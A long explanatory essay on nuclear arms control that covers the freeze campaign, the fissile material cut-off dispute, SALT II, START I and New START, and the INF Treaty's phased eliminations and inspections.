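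The National Academies trace how quickly the idea of a freeze spread. Voters in western Massachusetts approved it in November 1980. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in Congress, and in a poll the next month, 74 per cent of respondents favoured a verifiable freeze by both countries. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution that August by 204 votes to 202. It passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but with so many amendments that both supporters and opponents claimed victory.

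On 31 March 1982, President Ronald Reagan rejected an immediate freeze, saying the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". He backed a rival resolution under which a freeze would come only after both sides had cut their weapons to equal and much lower levels.

Neither side was clearly ahead overall. The Soviet Union had more long-range missiles on land and at sea (about 2,350 to nearly 1,600) and more than twice as many warheads on its land-based missiles. The United States had more long-range bombers (over 300 to about 150) and more strategic warheads in total (roughly 9,000 to between 7,000 and 8,000). The Soviet advantage was much clearer in Europe, where critics of the freeze counted some 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles that could hit American allies, and no comparable American ones. Reagan could therefore cite a real Soviet lead in land-based missiles and in Europe,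 while Forsberg's supporters could cite total warheads to argue that the two sides were about equal.

Reagan's case was stronger on what each side was about to build. In the previous ten years the Soviet Union had deployed three new types of intercontinental missile, while the United States had deployed none. The United States was now preparing its replacements: the MX missile, a new submarine missile, two new bombers, and cruise and Pershing II missiles for Europe. A freeze would have stopped all of them and left the new Soviet missiles in place.

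One reason Forsberg's supporters gave for the freeze was that the MX and the new submarine missile would threaten Soviet missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union would respond, and in a crisis both governments would be under pressure to fire before they lost their weapons. Critics replied that Soviet missiles already threatened American silos, and that the freeze would preserve this threat while banning the new American missiles meant to counter it. Supporters answered that without test flights, both sides would gradually lose confidence that their missiles were accurate enough for a first strike. This only partly answered the critics, because it would take years and they were worried about the danger in the meantime.

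Such a freeze also would not keep the balance constant. Forsberg proposed to leave air defences and anti-submarine weapons alone as long as they were not nuclear. Existing bombers and submarines would then face improving defences, which mattered more to the United States because it depended more on those bombers and submarines. The House added such defences to its resolution, which made verification harder. Even under a freeze, warheads would need fresh tritium, which decays with a half-life of about 12 years. Negotiators would have had to decide which repairs were allowed and which counted as improvements. Several people who accepted that the two sides were roughly equal opposed the freeze because they thought negotiating such details would take years and distract from agreements that were nearly ready.

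Brezhnev called for a freeze in May 1982, and on 15 December 1983 the UN General Assembly adopted a Soviet freeze resolution by 84 votes to 19, with the United States voting against. The two governments had reversed their positions of 1964, when the United States favoured a freeze and the Soviet Union opposed one. Since then the Soviet Union had completed a large build-up, and the United States was now beginning one.

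### A ban on producing fissile material

Governments can also freeze production of the material from which they make weapons. Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985) proposed a cut-off in the production of fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, to complement the rules for counting delivery vehicles. Every nuclear weapon contains at least a few kilograms of this material, because even a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off. A cut-off would therefore roughly limit the total number of warheads, however many a state put on each missile.

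American officials had favoured a cut-off partly because they were ahead. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state argued that it would preserve the American nuclear lead and open Soviet territory to inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal again in 1964, saying that inspection might reveal the size of its stockpile. The Joint Chiefs warned that year that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that the cut-off might then no longer benefit the United States. By 1982, Andrei Gromyko was proposing to end production as an early stage of disarmament (Federation of American Scientists, 1985).

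The current dispute is mainly between Pakistan and India. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, and in 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to negotiate one without settling whether it would cover existing stocks. In 2009 the conference adopted a programme that included the negotiations, but Pakistan then blocked the start of work, which it could do because the conference decides by consensus. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production alone would leave India's existing stocks untouched and make Pakistan's inferiority permanent. It also objects to the exemption that nuclear suppliers gave India in 2008, because it lets India import fuel for its power reactors and save its own uranium for weapons.

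Whether Pakistan is behind India depends on which material is counted. Each country has about 170 or 180 warheads. Outside estimates give India about 0.7 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium and Pakistan about half a tonne, but Pakistan also has several tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons, while India is thought to use most of its own as submarine fuel. On these figures, Pakistan is not behind. However, India also has several tonnes of plutonium from power reactors that are not under international inspection. This plutonium is less convenient for weapons but could still be used to make hundreds of them. If it is counted, a production cut-off would preserve a large Indian lead.

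Pakistan's objection is therefore reasonable if India would use its reactor plutonium for weapons. It also serves Pakistan's interests, because Pakistan can keep producing fissile material while the conference is deadlocked. A ban that included inspection of existing stocks would show how much of the objection is about India's lead, but India and several other nuclear powers want the treaty to cover only future production.

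There was still no treaty in August 2026. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan steps into Global Security Spotlight with UN Disarmament Presidency* (2026) listed it among the long-standing issues before the conference's 65 members. According to Arab News' *Pakistan assumes presidency of UN conference to prevent nuclear wars, space weaponization* (2026), Pakistan had just taken the chair for the last presidency of the 2026 session and would oversee the annual report on the conference's progress. Other nuclear arms control efforts had also stalled or failed. The treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February, and in May Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without an agreed text.

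### Unequal transfers

If a freeze favours the side with the larger stockpile, a possible remedy is for that side to give up more when the freeze begins. A White House list of January 1964, in the State Department's published records, already noted that transfers of uranium from weapons stocks to peaceful uses "need not be in the same amounts". The United States offered to pair the production cut-off with a transfer of 60,000 kilograms of its own weapons uranium and 40,000 kilograms of the Soviet Union's.

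In September 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, made the offer more concrete. Each country would obtain the material by destroying existing weapons, Aftergood writes in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*. The United States would thus have combined a production freeze with real and unequal disarmament. It still had to work out how inspectors could confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning its design, and the disarmament agency set out to study the problem.

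How generous the amounts were to the Soviet Union depends on how large the two stocks were. The transfer would have shrunk the absolute gap by 20 tonnes in any case, but it would not always have lowered the ratio. If the United States had *A* tonnes and the Soviet Union *B*, the new ratio would be (*A* − 60)/(*B* − 40), which is lower than *A*/*B* only if *A* is less than one and a half times *B*. If the stocks were 300 and 250 tonnes, for example, the transfer would leave 240 and 210, and the ratio would fall from 1.20 to 1.14. If they were 500 and 200 tonnes, it would leave 440 and 160, and the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 2.75.

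The Soviet stock was secret, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency described it as much lower than the American one in 1964. The 60:40 offer would probably have narrowed the gap in tonnes without lowering the ratio of American to Soviet stocks, and might have raised it. If the stocks were 500 and 200 tonnes, the United States would have had to transfer more than 100 tonnes against 40 to lower the ratio. Unequal transfers were a sound method, but the amounts offered were probably too small to fix the problem. The Soviet Union did not respond to Goldberg's proposal, and a better ratio would not have removed its objection to inspectors.

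### Which lead a freeze fixes

A freeze fixes the lead in whatever the parties agree to count, but other leads can keep growing. Whether a state gains from a freeze also depends on what would have happened without it. If state A would have added *a* weapons a year and state B would have added *b*, then after *t* years of a freeze, A's position relative to B is better by (*b* − *a*) × *t* weapons than it would have been. The state that planned to add more weapons gives up more, regardless of which state is ahead when the freeze begins.

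In 1964 a freeze would have favored the United States both because it was ahead and because the Soviet Union was going to build more. The United States led by about 600 land-based intercontinental missiles, but by 1972 it trailed by more than 500, so a freeze would have improved its relative position by more than 1,100 missiles. In 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers but was also the side still building them. It could accept a freeze because it kept its lead in launchers and remained free to improve its missiles. In 1982 the two sides were roughly level, and the United States had more to lose from a freeze because it was about to deploy new weapons.

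Officials within the same government sometimes disagree about which side's lead a freeze would preserve. In 1965 American officials considered banning underground nuclear tests above a certain seismic strength. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Joint Chiefs had access to the same intelligence, but the agency argued that the ban would preserve the American lead in small thermonuclear warheads. The Joint Chiefs argued that it would preserve the Soviet lead in large weapons, while the Soviet Union used the small tests that remained legal to catch up in the rest.

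## Unequal cuts to equal ceilings in SALT II and START I

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 left the Soviet Union with about 600 more missile launchers than the United States. In September 1972, the Senate adopted an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, to the resolution approving the agreement. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. American negotiators then worked towards equal ceilings.

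On 11 August 1972, in a statement that Arms Control Wonk (2009) reproduces, Jackson asked for equal numbers of launchers but also wanted to take account of throw-weight, the weight a missile can carry towards its targets. Two sides with equal numbers of launchers can differ greatly in throw-weight. The SS-18, the largest Soviet missile of the later 1970s, had nearly eight times the throw-weight of the American Minuteman III.

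He also limited the comparison to land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers of intercontinental range. This excluded American aircraft based in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union, although Moscow wanted them counted.

### Vladivostok, 1974

President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed near Vladivostok in November 1974 that each side could have 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,320 of which could carry multiple warheads. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), they also agreed to ban new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles.

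The argument over balance was mainly about which weapons to limit within the totals. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ford offered to ban missiles with a range of over 3,000 kilometres from American bombers if Brezhnev limited his heavy missiles with multiple warheads to 200. Brezhnev objected that this would violate the principle of equal security. In the end Ford dropped the limit on heavy missiles, and Brezhnev stopped insisting that American aircraft in Europe be counted.

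The joint statement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*, bases the future treaty on "equality and equal security". Americans could read this as a promise of equal numbers. For the Soviet Union, equal security also meant accounting for American bases near its borders and for British, French and Chinese nuclear weapons. This wording allowed both governments to sign without resolving the difference.

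Ford said the ceilings were well below the forces the two sides would otherwise have built over the next ten years, according to a statement in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. His claim depended on an arms race forecast that nobody could check. An editorial in Aviation Week (1974) countered that both countries could do pretty much what they already planned. The editorial was closer to the truth about reductions, since the Soviet Union had only about 100 systems to remove and the United States had none.

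### SALT II

Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets a ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles on entry into force, falling to 2,250 on 1 January 1981. The two sides would have had until the end of 1981 to finish dismantling the excess.

The two countries also exchanged official figures for their forces, which the Soviet government had refused to do in earlier talks. The United States declared 2,283 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union 2,504.

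| | Ceiling | US must remove | Soviet Union must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| On entry into force | 2,400 | 0 | 104 |
| By the end of 1981 | 2,250 | 33 | 150 |
| Total | | 33 | 254 |

The Soviet Union would therefore have dismantled almost eight systems for each American one. The real imbalance was larger, because the American total included about 200 old B-52 bombers in storage, and the United States could have met its quota by scrapping some of those.

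In return, the Soviet Union kept all 308 launchers for heavy missiles, a class the United States agreed not to build. Critics in the Senate thought this mattered much more than the 254 launchers. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* traced the dispute to different assumptions. Supporters thought the two forces were essentially equal, so small disparities did not matter, while opponents thought the United States was falling behind, so even small disparities mattered.

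After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and it never held one. Carter and then Ronald Reagan pledged to comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits, and in November it exceeded one of them by fitting another B-52 with cruise missiles.

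Informal compliance with SALT II worked fairly well as a freeze. For instance, the Soviet Union retired old submarines as it launched new ones. But informal compliance did not produce the reductions, because the duty to dismantle depended on the treaty taking effect. In 1990 the Soviet Union still had 2,500 delivery vehicles, only four fewer than in 1979.

### The starting point for START I

Reagan had reopened talks in 1982 under a new name, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, and President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the resulting treaty, START I, on 31 July 1991. Each side declared its holdings as of 1 September 1990 in an attached memorandum. Inspectors checked these figures in the first months after the treaty took effect, using methods the two countries had first tried under the INF Treaty.

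| Deployed forces, 1 September 1990 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,000 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missiles | 672 | 940 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 162 |
| Total delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Warheads on missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Warheads counted for bombers | 2,353 | 855 |
| Total warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Missile throw-weight, in tonnes | 2,361 | 6,626 |

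The Soviet Union had more missiles, more warheads on them and almost three times the throw-weight, while the United States had far more bombers and slightly more warheads in total. Equal ceilings would therefore require larger Soviet cuts in some categories and larger American cuts in others.

### Three deadlines

The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* schedules reductions in three phases, ending 36, 60 and 84 months after entry into force. Each phase has its own ceilings on delivery vehicles, total warheads and warheads on missiles. Subtracting each ceiling from a side's declared holdings gives the smallest cut that side could make and still comply.

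| Category and deadline | Ceiling | US minimum cut | Soviet minimum cut | Largest gap just before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles, 36 months | 2,100 | 146 | 400 | 400 |
| Delivery vehicles, 60 months | 1,900 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Delivery vehicles, 84 months | 1,600 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| All warheads, 36 months | 9,150 | 1,413 | 1,121 | 1,413 |
| All warheads, 60 months | 7,950 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
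| All warheads, 84 months | 6,000 | 1,950 | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| Missile warheads, 36 months | 8,050 | 160 | 1,366 | 1,366 |
| Missile warheads, 60 months | 6,750 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Missile warheads, 84 months | 4,900 | 1,850 | 1,850 | 1,850 |

The last column assumes that one side makes its whole cut at the start of a phase, that the other waits until the final day, and that neither cuts more than it must. The gap closes at the deadline because both sides are then at the same ceiling.

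The minimum cuts were unequal only in the first phase, which lasted three years. In that phase the Soviet Union had to remove nearly three times as many delivery vehicles as the United States and more than eight times as many missile warheads. The side that was ahead in a category therefore lost its lead there early, while both sides still had most of their weapons.

Dividing the cuts into phases more than halved the warhead gap that a country risked by going first. If the Soviet Union had gone straight to 6,000 warheads while the United States waited, the American lead would have been 4,563. With the phases, the largest possible gap was 1,950.

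That gap comes in the last phase, when forces are smallest. One side could have had 7,950 warheads to the other's 6,000, a lead of almost a third, compared with about 15 per cent in the earlier phases. A schedule designed only to limit the risk to whichever side cut first would have had smaller steps towards the end. But a country with 6,000 warheads, many of them on submarines at sea, could still retaliate after an attack, so the larger final step was probably not very dangerous.

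START I also combined parts of both sides' positions in the 1955 dispute over how one stage should lead to the next. Its deadlines ran automatically from entry into force, as the Soviet Union had wanted in 1955, and no council had to certify one phase before the next began. Inspectors were at work from the start, as the West had wanted. A government that found serious cheating could, as a last resort, withdraw on six months' notice.

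### Halving the heavy missiles

The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each, and these 3,080 warheads were the main reason American planners feared a first strike on their silos. The final limit was 154 heavy missiles with 1,540 warheads. According to PNND's *START I Treaty*, the Soviet Union promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 launchers a year for seven years, a total of 154.

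The limit on heavy missiles applied to both countries, but the United States had none to destroy. The treaty also limited each side to 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight after seven years, so the Soviet Union had to give up about 46 per cent of its total, while the United States could have added more than 1,200 tonnes. Jackson's second measure, throw-weight, was now in a treaty, 19 years after his amendment. Even so, a Soviet force at the ceiling would have had about 50 per cent more throw-weight than the American force of 1990.

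The yearly quota made this part of the treaty easier to monitor than the rest. The other side could see within twelve months whether 22 silos had been eliminated, whereas under the general ceilings a government had up to three years before it had to show any reductions.

### What counts as one warhead

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the totals of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986. Their negotiators needed almost five more years to finish the treaty. They spent much of that time on counting rules, which determined how the equal totals would apply to two very different forces.

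Where possible, negotiators avoided rules that required looking inside each missile. They assigned every existing missile type a fixed number of warheads. They also counted each launcher as holding a missile even if it was empty, so a country could not meet its quota by moving a missile from its silo to storage nearby.

A new type of missile counted for at least the largest number of warheads it had released, or simulated releasing, in a test flight. Its throw-weight also set a minimum. If a missile of ordinary design had a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and had been tested with 100-kilogram warheads, 40 per cent of its throw-weight would be enough for 4.4 warheads, so it would count for at least four, even if every test had used only one. This reduced the incentive to test a large missile with a light load and add more warheads later.

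It was harder to agree on how to count bombers. They take hours to reach their targets and have to get past air defences, which START I did not limit. The United States therefore argued that bombers were of little use for a surprise attack and should count for less than missiles. It also had three and a half times as many bombers as the Soviet Union, so it had more to gain from counting them this way.

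Under the final rules, a bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead. For bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the United States could count its first 150 as ten warheads each and the Soviet Union its first 180 as eight each. The permitted loads were 20 for the American bombers and 16 for the Soviet ones, so each bomber counted as half its permitted load. The counted totals for these bombers were nearly equal, at 1,500 warheads for the United States and 1,440 for the Soviet Union.

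Suppose the United States had 4,900 warheads on missiles, 100 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each, and another 100 with 16 bombs each. It would have 8,500 weapons, but the treaty total would be exactly 6,000, because the bombers' 3,600 weapons would count as only 1,100. The Soviet Union could use the same discount, but only if it spent heavily on new bombers. An equal ceiling in treaty warheads could therefore leave the United States with a substantial lead in actual warheads.

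The 1962 drafts had no such rule for comparing different weapons. Nobody could prove that a bomber full of bombs was equivalent to one missile warhead, so the negotiators agreed to count it as one. The rule favored the United States, and the Soviet Union accepted it in a treaty that favored the Soviet side elsewhere, for instance by allowing it 154 heavy missiles when the United States had none.

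In the last weeks of bargaining, the two sides argued over "downloading", which meant removing warheads from an existing missile and counting it as carrying fewer. This let a country reduce its total while keeping its missiles, but it could later put the warheads back. The treaty allowed each side to download up to 1,250 warheads. If a country took more than two off a missile, it generally had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. In the worst case, a state at the final ceiling that restored all 1,250 would have had 7,250 warheads against 6,000. This possible breakout was about two-thirds as large as the biggest gap in the schedule.

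### Four successors to one signatory

Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union dissolved, leaving its long-range weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In May 1992 all four signed a protocol in Lisbon that made them parties to START I, and the three smaller countries promised to give up nuclear weapons altogether.

In November the Russian parliament approved START I on condition that the other three first joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine, which had some 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, wanted security assurances and compensation before it gave them up. This new dispute over sequencing held up the whole START schedule.

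Ukraine, Russia and the United States resolved the impasse in January 1994 by agreeing to a small phased exchange. Within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia for dismantling, and Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tonnes of uranium for Ukrainian power stations. On 5 December 1994, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and START I entered into force. The treaty's three reduction deadlines then fell in December of 1997, 1999 and 2001.

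The delay did little harm to the reductions, since both sides had already begun retiring older weapons. The Soviet break-up made the cut in heavy missiles easier for Russia. Kazakhstan had 104 of the 308 SS-18 launchers and gave them all up, so Russia had to destroy only 50 of its own to reach 154.

By 5 December 2001 the United States had reduced its arsenal to about 1,240 delivery vehicles and 5,950 warheads, and Russia to about 1,140 and 5,520. Both countries were far below START I's ceiling of 1,600 delivery vehicles. Russia could not afford to replace its ageing missiles, so part of its reduction would probably have happened without a treaty. The American warhead total was only about 50 below the limit, which suggests that the treaty constrained the United States.

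### From START II to New START

A second treaty, START II, would have made deeper cuts in two phases, but it never took effect. The Russian parliament made its approval depend on American ratification of agreements on missile defence. NTI's *START II* records that Russia withdrew on 14 June 2002, after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. A short treaty signed in Moscow that May lowered the limits on warheads, but the two countries relied on START I's inspections to check them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011). Those inspections ended when START I expired in December 2009.

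New START, in force from February 2011, set equal limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two forces were by then much closer in size, and the negotiators set a single deadline seven years away, with no intermediate ceilings. They counted the actual number of warheads on each missile but still undercounted bomber weapons, treating each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it could carry.

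Verification broke down while the limits were still in force. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump called this a good idea but gave no formal answer, according to Kommersant's *Гатилов* (2026).

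New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving Russia and the United States without binding limits on their nuclear forces for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. He pointed to China's build-up and to Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover.

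Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal agreement to observe the old limits for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On 11 February Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026) found no sign of progress towards a new agreement.

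Lavrov's promise amounts to a conditional freeze without inspectors. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. Each country has about 4,000 warheads but has deployed only about 1,700, according to estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), so either could load some of the rest onto existing missiles. The estimate of 1,700 does not by itself show a violation, because it includes bomber weapons that the treaty counted at less than their full number.

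By the summer the Russian position had hardened. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that in July the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, accused the United States of choosing an arms race after Washington refused to observe the limits voluntarily. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) marked six months without arms control and described Washington as unwilling to hold talks under current conditions.

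Including China would reopen the choice between equal cuts and equal ceilings. China has somewhat more than 600 warheads, so a freeze or proportional cuts would leave it far behind the United States and Russia. An equal ceiling near the New START level would permit a large Chinese build-up, and one near China's present level would require the United States and Russia to give up most of their weapons first. China has rejected three-way reduction talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia wants any wider treaty to include Britain and France.

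On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

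## The two-phase elimination of missiles under the INF Treaty

START I left each side with thousands of warheads, but the earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, eliminated all of both sides' land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and both finished on time in May 1991. The ban on building new ones lasted until 2019.

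### How the Soviet Union came to accept the larger cut

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit all of Western Europe but not the United States. NATO responded in December 1979 with a plan to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest cruise missiles. The plan also called for the United States to offer talks in the meantime on limiting both sides' missiles.

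In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missile deployment in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. The Soviet Union would have given up hundreds of existing missiles, while the United States would have given up missiles it had not yet deployed. The Soviet Union refused, and its negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles reached Europe.

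The deployment gave the United States something to trade. A Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, whereas the SS-20 threatened American allies and China. Under a ban, the Soviet Union would remove a direct threat to itself by giving up missiles that could not reach the United States. Exchanging two missiles for one was therefore less lopsided than it looks. This supports the critics of the freeze campaign, since a freeze in 1982 would have stopped the deployment. But the American missiles did not produce a treaty by themselves, as Moscow made its main concessions only after Gorbachev took office in 1985.

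At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on a ceiling of 100 intermediate-range warheads each, with none in Europe, and the Soviet side stopped asking that British and French missiles be counted. On 28 February 1987, the Soviet government offered to sign a separate INF agreement without waiting for a settlement on missile defence. By July it had accepted data exchange, observed elimination and on-site inspection in principle, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021). That month Gorbachev also gave up the last 100 warheads and agreed to ban shorter-range missiles, of which the Soviet Union had 387 deployed and the United States none.

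The ban on shorter-range missiles included the SS-23, or Oka, which *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, counts among the Soviet military's most advanced systems. Soviet officers put its range at 400 kilometres, which would have placed it outside the treaty.

One dispute late in the negotiations was about sequencing. West Germany owned 72 shorter-range Pershing IA missiles, whose nuclear warheads belonged to the United States. The Soviet Union wanted those warheads eliminated, but the United States refused to negotiate over an ally's missiles. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle the missiles after the two superpowers had eliminated theirs. The negotiators then wrote a rule that applied to this case without naming West Germany. The United States and the Soviet Union had to eliminate their own missiles 15 days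 before the end of the elimination period, and in those 15 days a party would withdraw and destroy any re-entry vehicles (the casings that carry warheads) released from "existing programs of cooperation".

### Counting warheads on the way to zero

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. From that day neither side could produce or flight-test any of the banned missiles, so a freeze began together with the reductions. The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) gave the two sides 18 months to eliminate shorter-range missiles, with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. They had three years to eliminate intermediate-range missiles in two phases, and both had to reach a common level after 29 months.

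That common level consisted of several limits, all expressed in warheads. Each side could keep deployed launchers for up to 171 warheads, deployed missiles carrying up to 180, and a total of up to 200 warheads on all its missiles, including those in storage. The margin between 171 and 180 presumably left room for a few spare missiles at the bases.

An SS-20 launcher held one missile with three warheads, so a limit of 171 warheads allowed the Soviet Union 57 launchers. The United States could keep 171 Pershing II launchers, which held one single-warhead missile each, or 42 cruise missile launchers, which held four. If the negotiators had limited each side to 171 missiles instead, the Soviet Union could have entered the last phase with 513 warheads against 171. The choice of unit affected only the balance during the reductions, because both sides would end with none of these missiles. The 1961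 principles were meant to protect that balance but did not specify how to measure it.

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the baseline figures that the two governments declared as of 1 November 1987. They had similar numbers of deployed missiles, 429 American and 470 Soviet. But 405 of the Soviet missiles were SS-20s, which carried more than one warhead each, while the other 65 were old single-warhead SS-4s.

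| Intermediate-range warheads | US, November 1987 | Soviet Union, November 1987 | Limit after 29 months | US minimum cut | Soviet minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On deployed missiles | 429 | 1,280 | 180 | 249 (58%) | 1,100 (86%) |
| On all missiles | 689 | 2,126 | 200 | 489 (71%) | 1,926 (91%) |

In the first phase, the Soviet Union had to remove more than four deployed warheads for each American one. In the second phase, which lasted seven months, both sides went from equal levels to zero. START I later followed the same pattern.

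Moving first was not very dangerous for either side. If the United States had immediately cut its deployed warheads to 180 and the Soviet Union had waited for the deadline, the Soviet lead would have grown from 851 to 1,100. If the Soviet Union had gone first, it would have trailed by 249. Each country also had some 10,000 strategic warheads, so even the last step to zero disarmed neither of them. The treaty also discouraged waiting by requiring both sides to keep reducing throughout each phase and to withdraw missiles in complete units, such as whole SS-20 regiments.

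Under another clause, ballistic missiles could not make up a larger share of a side's remaining intermediate-range missiles than they had in November 1987. Without it, the United States might have scrapped its slow cruise missiles first and kept only Pershing IIs, the weapons that worried Moscow most. The ballistic share of the American missiles had been about 36 per cent, so at the limit of 200 the United States could have no more than 71 Pershing IIs. The clause did not constrain the Soviet Union, whose deployed intermediate-range missiles were all ballistic.

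The treaty put shorter-range missiles out of action well before they were destroyed. Each side had 90 days to move its deployed missiles and all their launchers to elimination sites, and the sites for missiles had to be at least 1,000 kilometres from those for launchers. The Soviet Union sent the missiles to Saryozek in Kazakhstan and the launchers to Stankovo in Byelorussia. A government that changed its mind after three months would still have had most of its missiles, but it would have had to reunite them with their launchers before firing them, and the other side would probably have noticed.

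The treaty counted warheads but did not require anyone to destroy the nuclear explosives. FAS's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* allowed a missile's owner to remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before destroying the missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the owner could then adapt the warhead for a weapon the treaty did not cover. The cuts therefore reduced the number of missiles in this range, but not necessarily the number of warheads.

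### What each side showed before it destroyed anything

In 1961 Zorin refused to let inspectors check the weapons a state still held, calling such checks legalised espionage. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union accepted them from the second month. It also declared the coordinates of every missile base, and the number of missiles at each, before it destroyed any under the treaty.

Several things made this easier to accept than it would have been in 1961. The missiles would all be gone within three years, so a list of their locations would soon lose its military value. An SS-20 could also leave its base and move within a larger deployment area. The treaty did not open the bases of the long-range missiles and submarines on which Soviet deterrence mainly depended.

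Each side then checked the other's declarations on site in baseline inspections, which ran from 1 July to 29 August 1988. American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams made 31 inspections in the United States and Western Europe. Together they recorded 7,681 items, according to FAS. An inspection team could wait until it had arrived in the country to name the site it wanted to see. Its hosts then had nine hours to get it there, which left little time to move an undeclared missile.

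The Soviet Union destroyed its first missile, an SS-20, on 22 July, while the baseline inspections were still under way. The United States destroyed its first on 8 September. The seven-week gap made no difference, despite four decades of argument about who should disarm first.

Inspectors then watched as crews burned the missiles or blew them up and cut the launching mechanisms in two. The cuts were made away from the assembly joints so that nobody could bolt the halves back together. The treaty also allowed each side to eliminate up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months, and the Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s this way, according to FAS. The two sides agreed to collect only the flight data they needed for range safety, to prevent these launches from doubling as weapons tests.

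By the middle of 1990, according to FAS, the Soviet Union had destroyed all its shorter-range missiles and 454 of its 654 SS-20s. The 29-month limit allowed it at most 66 SS-20s by the end of October, so it had to destroy at least 134 more in five months. Soviet crews blew up the last two SS-20s on 12 May 1991 at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, and cut up the last launchers on 28 May, three days before the final deadline.

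When a base had no missiles left, its owner demolished the special structures, ended all related activity and declared the site closed. The other side then had 60 days to conduct a close-out inspection. FAS's *INF Closeout Inspections* says both countries inspected every site the other declared closed. Besides the elimination inspections, which showed that particular missiles were gone, the close-out inspections showed that the bases could no longer support others like them.

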